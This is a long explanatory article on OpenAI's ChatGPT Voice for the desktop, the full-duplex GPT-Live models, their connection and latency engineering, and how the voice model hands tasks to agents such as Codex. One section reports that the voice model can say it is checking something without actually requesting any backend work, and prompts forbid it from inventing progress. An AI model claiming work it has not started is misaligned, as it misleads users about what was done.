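# ChatGPT Voice on the desktop: controlling a computer and AI agents by speech with GPT-Live

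## What OpenAI released in July 2026

ChatGPT Voice lets users hold spoken conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant. On 23 July 2026, OpenAI added it to the ChatGPT desktop app for macOS and Windows and connected it to the company's agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks instead of answering single questions. Users can now ask aloud for several tasks, keep talking while the agents work, and change the instructions along the way. The feature uses speech models from OpenAI's GPT-Live family.

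*OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's example of intended use, a work trip. The user asks ChatGPT to check a calendar for conflicts, search the inbox for flight changes and prepare notes for the meetings. The agents do this in the background while the user makes coffee or works on something else. The user can start the conversation with a Voice button in the app, or with a hotkey while another program is open. Forlini did not report trying the example.

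Users could already request most of this by typing. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, from 9 July the same desktop app included an agent that could work across a user's files and connected apps, such as mail and calendar. Two weeks later, OpenAI added the ability to direct that agent through live conversation. ChatGPT offers dictation separately. According to OpenAI's *Using voice*, a short guide to the desktop feature, dictation only turns speech into the text of a prompt, which the user then sends, whereas Voice keeps a conversation going while the work continues.

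### Agents, ChatGPT Work, Codex and threads

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools. It may open a web page, read a file or run a command, then use the result to choose the next step. If a user asks about flight changes, an ordinary chatbot can explain how to look for them, but an agent with access to the user's inbox can search it.

The desktop app has two such agents alongside Chat, the familiar mode for quick questions. ChatGPT Work is for longer office tasks. It researches a topic, analyses information, and produces documents, spreadsheets, presentations or simple websites. Codex is for software development. It writes and debugs code, runs tests and reviews changes. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, Work runs on OpenAI's computers when used on the web or a phone, and cannot directly reach files on the user's machine. In the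 desktop app, it can use local files and programs if the user permits it. Codex can work with local folders and the terminal, where programmers type commands.

A thread is one task or chat with its own history, in which one agent works. Several threads can run at once. According to the app's update notes, quoted on the day of the release by Hall (2026) in *OpenAI updating ChatGPT desktop app with GPT Voice for talking through work*, users can open a new chat or task in voice mode and then ask ChatGPT to "start, check, or steer work in other threads". A user can therefore manage the other threads by speaking in one. In the work-trip example, the calendar check might run in one thread and the meeting notes in another, though OpenAI's description doesn't specify how the app would divide the errands.

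Voice is also useful within a single thread. In an example from the guide to the desktop feature, the user asks for three ideas for a team event, has ChatGPT turn the best two into a five-slide deck, and then asks to see the latest version and what still needs a decision. Each request builds on the one before, so the user does not have to repeat the brief.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu Release Notes* describes the release to business and university customers as two separate experiences. "Voice in Chat" is for asking questions and exploring ideas, while "Voice in Work and Codex" can control the computer and coordinate several agents, conversations and projects. According to OpenAI's help page, Voice can use only the tools and permissions that Work or Codex already has, so a spoken request gives no more access than a typed one. Rao (2026), in *ChatGPT Voice can now supercharge your desktop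 tasks*, therefore overstates what Voice can do by writing that it can do practically everything on a desktop on the user's behalf.

### From Advanced Voice Mode to GPT-Live-1.1

OpenAI had already brought live voice to the desktop on 30 October 2024, when it released Advanced Voice Mode in its macOS and Windows apps, as TechRadar's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode on desktop* reported. That system handled speech within one model but waited for the user to stop talking before it replied. OpenAI's *ChatGPT macOS app release notes* for 19 December 2024 describe using voice with other apps, such as terminals and note-taking tools. OpenAI recommended this for live debugging, thinking through documents or getting feedback on speaker notes. Users could talk about the text in the other app, but they could not hand a longer task to an agent.

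Then OpenAI withdrew voice from the Mac app. In a notice dated 11 December 2025, which appears in the general ChatGPT release notes but not the Mac ones, OpenAI said it would retire the feature on 15 January 2026 to focus on "more unified and improved voice experiences across our apps". Voice stayed in the Windows app, on phones and on the website. Mendes, in *You’ll soon lose access to ChatGPT’s Voice feature on macOS*, guessed that OpenAI was rebuilding the feature and that the loss would be temporary. The guess was right, and voice returned to the Mac app a little over six months after its removal.

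Voice returned in July in a new desktop app rather than the one that had lost it. OpenAI had released a separate Codex app, for running several coding agents in parallel, on the Mac on 2 February 2026 and on Windows on 4 March. On 9 July it introduced ChatGPT Work and the new desktop app, which combined Chat, Work and Codex. Codex app users got the new app through an ordinary update, but users of the old ChatGPT app, which OpenAI renamed ChatGPT Classic, had to download it. OpenAI added the new agent features only to the new app.

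According to OpenAI's own notes, Codex and ChatGPT Work remained distinct: Codex kept its own view and history inside the joint app, and Work was a new agent beside it. Press accounts can mislead on this point. Forlini, for example, wrote that OpenAI merged Codex into ChatGPT to form a product called ChatGPT Work.

OpenAI released GPT-Live one day before the joint app. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), dated 8 July, announced two models, GPT-Live-1 for paying users and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini for free users, on iOS, Android and the ChatGPT website. Both can listen and speak at the same time, and they pass harder questions to a second model, initially GPT-5.5. OpenAI also predicted in the post that voice would "over time" become usable for longer and more agentic work. The first such product came fifteen days later, when version 26.715 of the desktop app brought GPT-Live to macOS and Windows.

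OpenAI updates the speaking model and the model behind it on separate schedules, so the later changes fall into two groups that are easy to confuse. On 9 September, ChatGPT Voice added a choice of GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder reasoning. Two weeks later, Hall (2026) wrote in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* that the three GPT-6 models could now "power" Voice. These models reason in the background, while a GPT-Live model still listens and talks.

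On 10 September OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers through its API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers can pair the voice model with a backend of their choice, including one from another company, and set the model's tone and pace. The model can also answer telephone calls. The post includes sample code that connects GPT-Live-1 to Codex, so a developer can build a smaller version of what the desktop app does.

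On 15 October, OpenAI began to roll out a new speaking model, GPT-Live-1.1, and a mini version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip. The improvements were modest and mostly affected how the model sounds. Accents became more natural across languages; in July, OpenAI had warned of non-native accents and gaps in fluency. The model also gained a wider range of short phrases to tell the user that it is searching. OpenAI added new voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish, plus one more in English. In its note on the update, OpenAI did not claim better turn-taking or more reliable handling of tasks. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, lists the two 1.1 models as those now used for the Live option.

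### What phones lacked at launch, and what only Macs have

The version of 8 July was much more of a conversation partner than an assistant with access to the user's affairs. It could search the web, use ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats and show visual cards for things like the weather. Thurrott, a technology news site, noted on the day that it did not yet support connected apps and plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to services such as a mail account. The work-trip example would therefore have failed at its first step on a phone, since GPT-Live had no way into the calendar. OpenAI closed most of the gaps over the following months:

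| Missing from GPT-Live on phones and the web on 8 July | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Video and screen sharing | Still missing in late October; subscribers can switch to Advanced Voice Mode on a phone |
| Connected apps and plugins | Added on 23 September |
| Voice control of ChatGPT Work, which came out on 9 July | Added on 23 September |
| Use inside Projects, ChatGPT's folders of related chats and files | Added on 7 August |
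| Access for Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts | Rollout to Enterprise and Edu began on 23 July; the current help page includes Business too |

OpenAI's statements about file uploads are inconsistent. The July announcement lists them among the things that Voice "continues to support", while the release notes present them as new to GPT-Live on 7 August. The July post was most likely describing ChatGPT Voice as a whole, including its older modes, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

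For two months, users could direct these agents by live conversation only in the desktop app. As a partial exception, iPhone owners who had paired their phone with a computer could use the desktop version of Voice through Remote, a feature that lets the phone control an app running on the computer.

The July release was nearly the same on macOS and Windows. On both systems, a user can talk to Work and Codex, start and redirect threads, and have an agent operate other programs. On a Mac, the user can also turn on a setting called Screen context and say "Take a look at this" to send ChatGPT an Appshot, a capture of the frontmost window. Rao and Hall both described this as a Mac-only feature. A Windows user can describe the window aloud or attach a file instead, but this is slower and loses some of the benefit of talking.

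The gap between Voice on macOS and Windows probably widened in August, although OpenAI did not present this as a change to Voice. On 13 August it introduced Computer History, an optional record of a user's activity in selected apps and websites, and a week later it released a plugin that reads and sends Apple Messages. Both work only on Macs. Voice uses whatever tools the selected agent has, so Mac users can presumably use both by speech. OpenAI also released a public preview of the desktop app for Linux on 14 August, but it cannot yet control other programs, and OpenAI lists only macOS and Windows as supporting desktop Voice.

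### OpenAI's aim and its user numbers

When GPT-Live came out, Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw it as a step toward making voice the main way people use AI. OpenAI's statement to Fortune about the desktop release was about work. It described a future in which users talk through what they need and ChatGPT can "start moving multiple tasks forward at the speed of your ...".

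There are commercial reasons too. Forlini pointed out that the desktop release puts voice in front of programmers, who use AI heavily and whom many consider among the most lucrative customers. GPT-Live may also end up in OpenAI's own device, which Bloomberg has reported will be a home speaker. If so, the desktop app lets the company test early how people direct agents mainly by talking, while they still have a screen to use when speech isn't enough.

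The published user numbers are little help in estimating how many people have taken this up. OpenAI said in the GPT-Live announcement that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week. That figure counts Voice and Dictation together, so it includes people who only dictate their prompts. It also dates from the day GPT-Live began to roll out, so it describes use of the older voice modes.

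OpenAI said Codex had five million weekly users when the joint app launched on 9 July. Later that month Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees Codex at OpenAI, posted that it had reached 10 million users. The two figures can't be compared directly, because Forlini reports the second without a time period. Forlini also treats Codex and ChatGPT Work as one product, so the second figure may include people who use Work and never write code. Both figures include people who use these agents by keyboard, who made up nearly all users before 23 July.

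## How GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time

GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it can listen while it speaks, as people can on a telephone call. OpenAI's two earlier voice systems worked in turns. The difference affects ordinary conversation. Suppose a user planning the work trip says "Check my calendar for Thursday", pauses for 0.8 seconds, and adds "and Friday". ChatGPT starts to list the meetings, and the user cuts in with "only the afternoons". The three systems would each handle the pause and the interruption differently.

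### A chain of three models

The original ChatGPT Voice, now called Standard Voice Mode, ran three models one after another. The first transcribed the user's speech, the second wrote a reply to the transcript, and the third read the reply aloud. The system had to detect that the user had finished before the second model could start, usually by waiting for silence. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes older systems of this kind that ended the user's turn after about 300 milliseconds of silence. Under that rule, if the user paused after "Thursday", the system would start work on Thursday well before the user added "and Friday".

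The chain also loses information because a transcript leaves out tone and pace. A speaker who keeps their pitch up on "Thursday" often means to go on, but the language model receives only the word. The three models' delays add up, too. Agora, which sells real-time audio networks, played identical recorded speech to all three ChatGPT systems on an iPhone the day after GPT-Live came out. Standard Voice Mode took about five seconds to start each reply, according to Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026).

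### One audio model and a turn detector

Advanced Voice Mode's single model processed sound directly, which preserved the speaker's tone and saved time. But it could not start until a turn detector, a small separate model, estimated that the speaker had finished.

OpenAI documents two kinds of detector for its Realtime API, the developer service for its turn-based speech models. The default one waits for silence, and the sample settings in OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* set that wait to 0.5 seconds. At that setting, the 0.8-second pause ends the turn, and the model starts answering about Thursday alone. A developer could raise the wait to one second so that this user could finish, but every reply would then start at least a second late, even after a "yes".

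The other detector also analyzes the user's words. According to OpenAI's developer reference, it estimates how likely it is that the user has finished, and waits longer after a trailing "uhhm". This helps people who hesitate audibly but adds some delay. The detector would probably still fail in this example, because "Check my calendar for Thursday" is a complete sentence.

Justin Uberti, who leads OpenAI's work on real-time AI, likened the arrangement to "asking a child to make decisions for an adult", as quoted in BlogGeek.me's *OpenAI just changed how Voice AI is built*. The detector must be small to be fast, but it decides when a far more capable model may begin. Uberti added that even 95% accuracy would not be good enough. In a conversation with a hundred turns, the detector would make about five mistakes.

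### What the full-duplex model decides

GPT-Live's voice model receives audio continuously, including silence, even while it is speaking. There is no separate detector in the audio path. According to OpenAI, the model decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can also produce a backchannel, a short sign of listening such as "mhmm" that doesn't take over the conversation.

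When the user pauses after "Thursday", GPT-Live can stay quiet for another fraction of a second, then decide again whether to speak, with a little more audio. If it has already begun with "Sure, on Thursday", it can still hear "and Friday" and include the second day. If it hears "only the afternoons" while it is talking, it can use the words, the voice and its own unfinished sentence to work out whether this is a new instruction, a murmur of agreement or someone else in the room.

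A turn detector has to commit to a single guess about whether the user has finished, and if it wrongly decides they have, the large model starts working on half a request. GPT-Live instead makes many smaller guesses and can correct a bad one a moment later. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes too far in calling the single guess "redundant", because GPT-Live still has to judge when to speak.

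In Agora's tests, GPT-Live made different kinds of errors from older voice systems. When a speaker deliberately interrupted, it took about 1.4 seconds to fall silent, roughly half a second longer than Advanced Voice Mode, but it was much less likely to stop by accident. When Agora played 60 coughs and snatches of background speech over each system's replies, GPT-Live stopped for one of them and Advanced Voice Mode for 22. In a noisy room where nobody was addressing it, GPT-Live answered background voices in 4 of 30 ten-second trials, which the older systems never did. Agora used one phone and one account, with 30 trials per condition, so small differences in the results mean little, though the difference between 1 and 22 accidental stops is large.

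### Keeping the audio moving

When audio arrives slightly late in a continuous voice system, the user hears a gap, whereas in a turn-based system the reply just starts later. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes a design meant to prevent such gaps, in which a separate path carries only audio between the user's app and the voice model. Searches, tool use and saving the conversation happen elsewhere. The voice side sends requests without waiting for the results, so a slow calendar lookup delays the answer that depends on it but doesn't interrupt ChatGPT's speech.

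OpenAI also rewrote the software that moves the audio, replacing Python with Go, a programming language better suited to precise timing. The new system delivers 95% of its audio frames, which are short slices of sound, within a delay that the old one met for only half of them.

The audio travels over WebRTC, the standard that web browsers use for live calls. If data arrives late, WebRTC can stretch the sound slightly to cover the gap and then speed up playback to catch up. When Agora discarded 10% of the data the phone sent, GPT-Live's typical reply came 314 milliseconds later, while Advanced Voice Mode's came 2.4 seconds later. Agora could not tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the network software around it.

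The rest of ChatGPT still works in turns. The chat window shows separate messages, and parts of the analytics and safety systems rely on them too. A server uses partial transcripts and timing to divide the overlapping speech into messages after it is spoken. It keeps the newest message provisional until one speaker has talked for long enough, and it usually leaves out a brief "mm hmm". Because this turn detection happens outside the audio path, a wrong guess briefly misplaces a line of the transcript but doesn't cut the user off.

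Developers who use GPT-Live in their own products have to do this grouping themselves, because no event marks a completed turn, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's September announcement that the model "natively supports turn detection" for developers who want explicit boundaries.

### One conversation on one model instance

With a typical text chatbot, the app sends the conversation so far with each message, so any free server can answer. GPT-Live instead uses stateful inference. Each conversation reserves capacity on one running copy of the voice model, called an instance, which keeps its working state from one moment to the next. Much of this state is the key-value (KV) cache, which stores calculations about the tokens (small units of text or sound) already processed. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation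 for every new slice of audio.

Tying a conversation to one instance causes two problems. OpenAI shuts instances down when demand falls, and a long conversation eventually fills the context window, the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. It handles both with the same procedure:

1. The system starts a second instance while the first keeps talking.
2. It loads the conversation's context into the second instance.
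3. Both instances process the incoming audio in parallel until the second has caught up.
4. The system switches the audio to the second instance.

If the window is nearly full, the system also shortens the context before loading it, a step called compaction. Compaction makes the KV cache useless, because the stored calculations refer to text and sound that are no longer in the context. With a single instance, the user would hear silence while the cache was rebuilt, but here the first instance keeps the conversation going. BlogGeek.me describes the replacement as a second copy of the reasoning model, but OpenAI's documentation makes clear that it is a new voice model.

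OpenAI tells developers that the window holds 128,000 tokens and that the replacement starts once the conversation has used more than 90% of it. The new instance receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, which include recent messages and, if one is ready, a summary of older ones. That is about 7% of what the old instance held, but less wording is lost than this suggests, because the full window also contains audio tokens that never appear in the transcript. Still, OpenAI warns that older details may disappear, and tells developers to keep confirmed actions and the state of each task in their own software. It has not said whether the ChatGPT app uses the same limits. If it does, users can't rely on the voice model to retain a condition they mentioned only once, early in a long session.

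Researchers have found that full-duplex models can do worse than forget details in long conversations. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) warns that their speech quality can also decline and they can fail to answer at all. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) traces one such failure in Moshi, released by the French lab Kyutai in 2024, and PersonaPlex, Nvidia's model based on it. Both can start producing gibberish once the oldest entries drop out of the KV cache. Keeping the very first entry was enough to prevent this in every run tested, probably because every training example had begun with that entry.

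OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-Live ever had this problem. Its handover would plausibly avoid the problem, because each new instance builds a fresh cache that begins with the original instructions.

### From six round trips to one

Before any of this can start, the app and the server have to set up a connection. Each time one side sends a message and waits for the answer, the connection uses up one network round trip. Ordinary WebRTC needs six before both audio and other data can flow, because it stacks several older protocols that each go through their own introductions. Uberti and Philipp Hancke of Meta have proposed a shorter procedure to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Uberti and Hancke (2026), in *WebRTC Abridged Roundtrip Protocol (WARP)*, count the savings like this:

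| Step | Purpose | Round trips before | Round trips with WARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Exchange the details of the connection | 1 | 1 |
| ICE | Find a working network route | 1 | 1 |
| DTLS | Set up encryption | 2 | 0: a newer version needs only one, which runs during the ICE step |
| SCTP | Prepare a channel for data other than audio | 2 | 0: the settings travel with the signalling, and a duplicate security check goes |

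WARP therefore leaves two round trips. In its engineering account, OpenAI says WARP cuts them from six to one, but it counts signalling only in the six. A separate technique, Instant Connect, removes the signalling round trip from the wait by agreeing the details in advance, without reserving a server. If those details are out of date, no time is lost because the normal exchange is already under way. If a round trip takes 100 milliseconds, the two techniques together would reduce the wait from 600 milliseconds to 100.

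The gain is larger on poor connections. In one live deployment, which Uberti and Hancke don't name, WARP saved about four round trips in the typical case and about twelve in slow cases. WARP sends fewer messages, so fewer can be lost, and the sender can wait half a second or more before resending a lost one.

Connecting quickly matters because people start talking as soon as they press the button. If connecting takes too long, the system misses their first words and has no earlier conversation to help it fill the gap. Connecting sooner doesn't make ChatGPT reply faster once the conversation is going.

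Browsers support only some of these changes so far. According to BlogGeek.me, Chrome uses the newer encryption by default and is testing the SCTP change, but no browser yet runs encryption and route-finding together by default. OpenAI can build all of these changes into its own apps, so people who use ChatGPT in a browser presumably benefit less for now.

### The silent test and what failed in it

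Before the launch, OpenAI tested GPT-Live on real conversations by sending a small but growing share of live ChatGPT Voice sessions to both Advanced Voice Mode and GPT-Live. Users heard only Advanced Voice Mode. GPT-Live processed the same incoming speech, but the system discarded its output. In InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction*, Uberti explained that GPT-Live was effectively read-only in these tests and had no user credentials, so it could not act on anyone's account.

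Several things broke that artificial load tests had missed:

- **Capacity:** a supporting component reached its limit earlier than predicted, so requests piled up and delays grew. OpenAI had been asking how many requests one graphics processor could handle. It began to ask how many conversations the whole system could sustain with every audio frame on time.
- **Location:** in some regions, the graphics processors that ran the model were in a different place from the ordinary processors that fed them, which added delay.
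- **Long or broken sessions:** long conversations strained memory and storage. Users who simply disconnected exposed timing bugs in the shutdown procedure.
- **Monitoring:** some measurements mixed up different sources of delay, and averages hid individual instances that were failing. The settings in use had also drifted away from the ones that OpenAI had tested.

OpenAI responded with finer measurements, checks against settings known to work, and controls to shut off a faulty part quickly. It gave no figures for the number of sessions, the length of the test or the size of the delays.

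The test could show whether GPT-Live's machinery kept up, but not whether people found GPT-Live easier to talk to, a limit neither account discusses. The users were responding to Advanced Voice Mode, so when they interrupted, GPT-Live received interruptions of Advanced Voice Mode's replies instead of its own.

### GPT-Live beside published research

Full-duplex speech systems existed before GPT-Live. A survey by Lu and colleagues, which appeared shortly before GPT-Live, classifies more than a dozen of them by where the decision to speak or listen is made. In some, a controller outside the language model decides, much as a turn detector does. In others, a small predictor decides based on the language model's internal state. In Moshi, the decision is part of the model's output. Moshi processes the user's audio and its own as parallel streams of tokens, and can revise its decision with each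 new frame, 12.5 times a second. OpenAI describes GPT-Live as a single model that reasons over incoming and outgoing audio together. That sounds most like Moshi, but the description is too brief to be sure.

Full-duplex models have often been weaker than turn-based ones at everything except timing. *D2* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by retraining a capable turn-based model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, to listen while it speaks. The resulting model also updates 12.5 times a second. It took its turn successfully in 99.2% of tests, with a delay of 521 milliseconds, and handled 99.5% of interruptions. The delay is shorter than the roughly 1.1 seconds Agora measured for GPT-Live, but Agora's figure includes a real phone and network. OpenAI addresses the same weakness by handing hard questions to a second model.

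Researchers are also trying to control the timing better. *AdaptDuplex* (Zhou, Shang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write each decision as a separate token, so that an operator can make it more or less ready to interrupt without retraining it. Developers who use GPT-Live have looser control, because OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* has them describe the policy on backchannels and interruptions in ordinary words. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the timing directly. The model produces several versions of the same stretch of conversation, and training favours those that score best. OpenAI may do something similar, but it hasn't said so.

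The training data may matter more than any of these choices. Lu and colleagues found that many systems could in principle talk and listen at once, but managed only the kinds of interaction that their training and tests had covered. Public recordings suitable for this training are scarce, and companies mostly keep theirs secret. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists the data sources only in general terms, as public information from the internet and material from partners, users, human trainers and researchers. It omits how much recorded conversation the model learned from and how much of it had people talking over each other.

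At launch, OpenAI also withheld the models' size, architectural details and knowledge cutoff (the date their training data ends). It has since published the cutoff, 31 July 2025, on the model's developer page, *GPT-Live 1*. It has not published the number of parameters, the training method, how the model represents sound, or how many decisions the model makes per second.

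## How the voice model hands work to another model

GPT-Live can hand a request to a second model, a step OpenAI calls delegation. OpenAI calls the second model the backend, and it may be a single reasoning model or an agent such as Codex. GPT-Live can keep talking while the backend works.

When OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September, it published a short program that connects the voice model to Codex. Suppose a user of such a program asks aloud, "How long before an upload times out?" The answer is in the project's code, which the voice model has never received.

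### One question about a code repository

A repository is the folder that holds a project's code. The question passes through five steps on its way to a spoken answer:

1. **The delegation is created.** GPT-Live hears the question and requests help from the backend. The developer's application receives a notice with an ID for this piece of work.
2. **The context is passed on.** The application sends Codex the recent conversation, with an instruction to answer the latest question from the repository in two short spoken sentences.
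3. **The agent runs.** Codex searches the files and writes an answer. The sample lets it read the repository but not change it, and has it work without stopping for approval.
4. **The result is added to the conversation.** The application sends the answer to GPT-Live, labelled with the ID from step 1.
5. **The voice model says it.** GPT-Live gives the answer aloud, usually in its own words.

The sample opens one Codex thread and reuses it for every question, so a follow-up such as "And where do we set that?" goes to an agent that has already looked through the relevant files.

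OpenAI's sample leaves out the connection and the handling of the notice. Handling the notice is harder than it looks, because the notice doesn't contain the user's question. According to OpenAI's guide to delegation, it holds little more than the ID, a time and a destination. The application has to work out what the user wants from the transcript, which can lag behind the notice. For example, if the user asks "How long before an upload times out on mobile?", the transcript might still be missing "on mobile" when the notice arrives. OpenAI tells developers to hold the notice until they have enough text, or to have the assistant ask for clarification.

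The user may also change the question while Codex is searching. If they say "Sorry, I meant downloads", the published sample can still return the answer about uploads. A longer sample in OpenAI's migration guide numbers each version of a request and discards answers to old versions. That keeps GPT-Live from announcing an outdated result, which is enough for a read-only search, but it can't undo something the agent has already done, such as booking the wrong appointment.

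### Two ways to run the backend

OpenAI offers developers two main delegation modes. In client delegation, which the Codex sample uses, the developer's application runs the backend. In Responses delegation, OpenAI runs the backend through the Responses API, its general interface for models that reason and use tools.

| | Responses delegation | Client delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the request? | OpenAI's service, from the conversation | The application, from transcripts and its own records |
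| What can the backend be? | A supported OpenAI model | Any model, agent or service |
| How does the result return? | Directly to GPT-Live | Through the application, which can check, edit or discard it |
| When does it fit best? | When a model with a set of tools can do the job | When the developer already has an agent, or must review its results |

OpenAI recommends starting with Responses delegation. Developers can then change the backend model during a conversation, but switching to the other mode requires a new session.

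In Responses delegation, the application still runs the developer's own tools and checks permissions. After it returns a tool's result, it must send a second message prompting the backend to continue. Without that message, the backend waits, while GPT-Live can keep talking normally.

On 15 October OpenAI added a third destination, the Decisions API, which answers preset questions about the conversation in a fixed format. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes it as ten times as fast as the Responses API. It can run while the user is still speaking. The Decisions API would suit quick judgements, such as whether a caller wants to cancel an order, but the question about uploads still needs an agent that can search the code.

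### Separate instructions for talking and working

The voice model and the backend have separate prompts. The voice model's prompt covers its role, how it speaks and when to ask for help. The backend's prompt covers how to carry out the task and use tools.

OpenAI's migration guide illustrates this division of work with Rowan, an appointment assistant for a fictional repair company. The voice prompt covers Rowan's greeting, calm manner and habit of stopping when interrupted. The backend prompt tells the other model to ask for a missing time zone, check which times are free and get the caller's agreement to an exact slot before booking it. A few rules appear in both prompts, such as the rule against offering a slot that the booking tool hasn't returned.

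The voice model needs a plain description of what the backend can do to choose which requests to hand over. The description doesn't have to include the names of the backend's tools. For the upload question, "search and read this project's code" would probably be enough. Without a description, GPT-Live might try to answer from general knowledge.

Splitting one prompt into two can also introduce conflicts between them. If only the voice prompt includes an instruction to stop all work when the user interrupts, the user may believe a task has ended when it hasn't. OpenAI tells developers to compare both prompts with the original, resolve any conflicts, and enforce permissions in the application's code instead of relying on either prompt.

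### Spoken results and silent context

While the backend works, the application can send GPT-Live three kinds of text, each up to 500 tokens long:

- **Commentary** is for the user to hear. OpenAI trained the model to paraphrase it, so the exact wording may change.
- **Thinking** is silent context. GPT-Live doesn't read it out when it arrives, but can use it later if the user asks how the work is going.
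- **Instructions** change what the voice model does, for instance by telling it to drop a subject.

In the upload example, "Codex is searching the server settings and has no answer yet" would go in as thinking, and "Uploads time out after 60 seconds" as commentary. Pipecat, a toolkit for building voice agents, uses a similar division and by default instructs GPT-Live to speak only the backend's final answer.

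Silent context can influence what the model says later, so OpenAI's technical reference page *Fork WebSocket* describes it as "not a secrecy boundary". Developers therefore have to keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

OpenAI's service confirms each addition of text to the conversation, but this doesn't mean that GPT-Live has said anything or that the user has heard it. According to OpenAI's guide to managing sessions, the model may begin a reply before it has used the whole update.

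### Why "I'm checking that" proves little

OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* warns that a spoken phrase such as "I'm checking that" doesn't confirm that any backend work has started. The voice model produces speech and requests for work as separate outputs. To request work, GPT-Live has to generate a special marker, which the user never hears. If it says the phrase without generating the marker, the user waits for an answer even though no work has been requested.

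OpenAI's main remedy is a clearer prompt. Developers should list the requests that need the backend and tell GPT-Live to generate the marker before giving any answer that depends on the backend. The prompt should also tell the model not to guess the result while it waits. OpenAI advises writing the marker itself in the prompt instead of the phrase "delegate to the backend", but the sample prompt in its migration guide still uses that phrase.

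Two more sample prompts are for assistants that look things up in code. One has the assistant say "Okay, looking it up" and then stay silent until it has a verified result. The other allows short updates, but only when there is real progress. Both forbid the model from inventing progress.

The model may not follow these instructions every time. OpenAI doesn't report how often GPT-Live promises work that hasn't begun, so it is hard to judge how much the instructions help.

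Developers who use client delegation can also suppress the acknowledgment that GPT-Live gives automatically when it delegates. They set a short delay, 800 milliseconds in OpenAI's example, and send an empty piece of silent context before the delay ends. This also cancels the pending acknowledgments for all other delegations in the session. The model may still speak on its own, so the application has to control audio playback to guarantee silence.

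Codex may also finish its search without the user hearing the answer, because the user talked over it. Interrupting the voice model, for example by saying "Stop talking," doesn't stop the search. If the user says "Cancel that search," the application has to cancel it on the backend. OpenAI therefore tells developers to check separately what the backend did and what the user heard.

Desktop app users have a simpler way to check whether ChatGPT is working on a task when it says it is. According to OpenAI's guide to desktop Voice, the task's progress and finished files stay visible on the screen.

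### Preparing the backend before the first request

GPT-Live can fill a short wait with conversation, but not an indefinite one, so ChatGPT Voice prepares the backend in advance. Uberti and Malkani explain that when a voice conversation starts, the application server also opens a session with the reasoning model and loads the initial context into it. By the time the user asks for something that needs delegation, the reasoning model has already processed that context and only has to process what is new.

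The server keeps this session open for the whole conversation and sends later requests to the same place, where the system can reuse earlier calculations. If the machine running the session fails, the system can easily recover. OpenAI also adjusted how long the backend reasons, how much it may write and how many rounds of tool calls it makes. Uberti and Malkani don't report how much time any of this saved.

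With Responses delegation, OpenAI automatically keeps the connection to the backend open and prepares the known settings early. Developers who use client delegation have to arrange this themselves.

In either mode, an application can also read the transcript as it grows and start a search it will probably need before GPT-Live delegates anything. In the upload example, it could start looking for timeout settings once the transcript reads "How long before an upload", but it would have to discard the result if the sentence ended differently than expected.

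Preparation probably helps most with short requests. If Codex needs a minute to search a large repository, saving a second at the start makes little difference. The spoken conversation can continue during that minute, but the answer takes about as long as it would for a typed question.

### Turning continuous speech into messages

A transcript that started a new message at every change of speaker would split a question in two if GPT-Live spoke in the middle of it. For example, the user might say "How long before an upload times out", and then add "on mobile?" after GPT-Live says "mm-hmm".

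ChatGPT's server treats the newest message as provisional, so its text, timing and assigned speaker can still change. The server would normally leave out the "mm-hmm" and join the two halves of the question. If GPT-Live instead interrupted with something substantial, such as "Do you mean the app or the website?", that would often become a separate message. When the user talks over one of ChatGPT's answers, the server tries not to split the displayed answer.

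The server maintains two versions of the conversation. The chat window shows a provisional version, which can be corrected as more speech arrives, and a final record of what each side said is used for analytics. If the server finalized messages too early, the history would be fragmented and the message order might keep changing, but if it waited too long, the transcript and every feature that depends on it would lag behind the conversation.

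Uberti and Malkani don't specify which version of the transcript the backend model receives. Since delegation has to be quick, the model may well work from text that the server hasn't finalized. According to OpenAI's help page, even the finished transcript may differ from what was said, especially where people talk over each other. A user therefore can't always rely on it to settle whether ChatGPT misheard a request.

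Developers have to group the text themselves, and OpenAI advises them to keep this grouping separate from decisions about running or cancelling tasks. Otherwise, where they break a chat bubble could affect what the agent does.

### What OpenAI has documented for the desktop app

Uberti and Malkani describe ChatGPT Voice and list controlling the computer and coordinating agents in the desktop app among its uses. What they write about the separate path for delegation, the early preparation of the reasoning model and the two versions of the transcript therefore applies to the product itself. It is less clear whether the app also prepares a Codex or Work agent in advance, because they discuss only a reasoning model and its tools.

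Developer guides are the source for the two delegation modes, the notice that contains no question, the three kinds of added text and the advice about false promises. The desktop app may use something similar, but OpenAI hasn't published the app's internal messages or the prompt that tells its voice model when to delegate.

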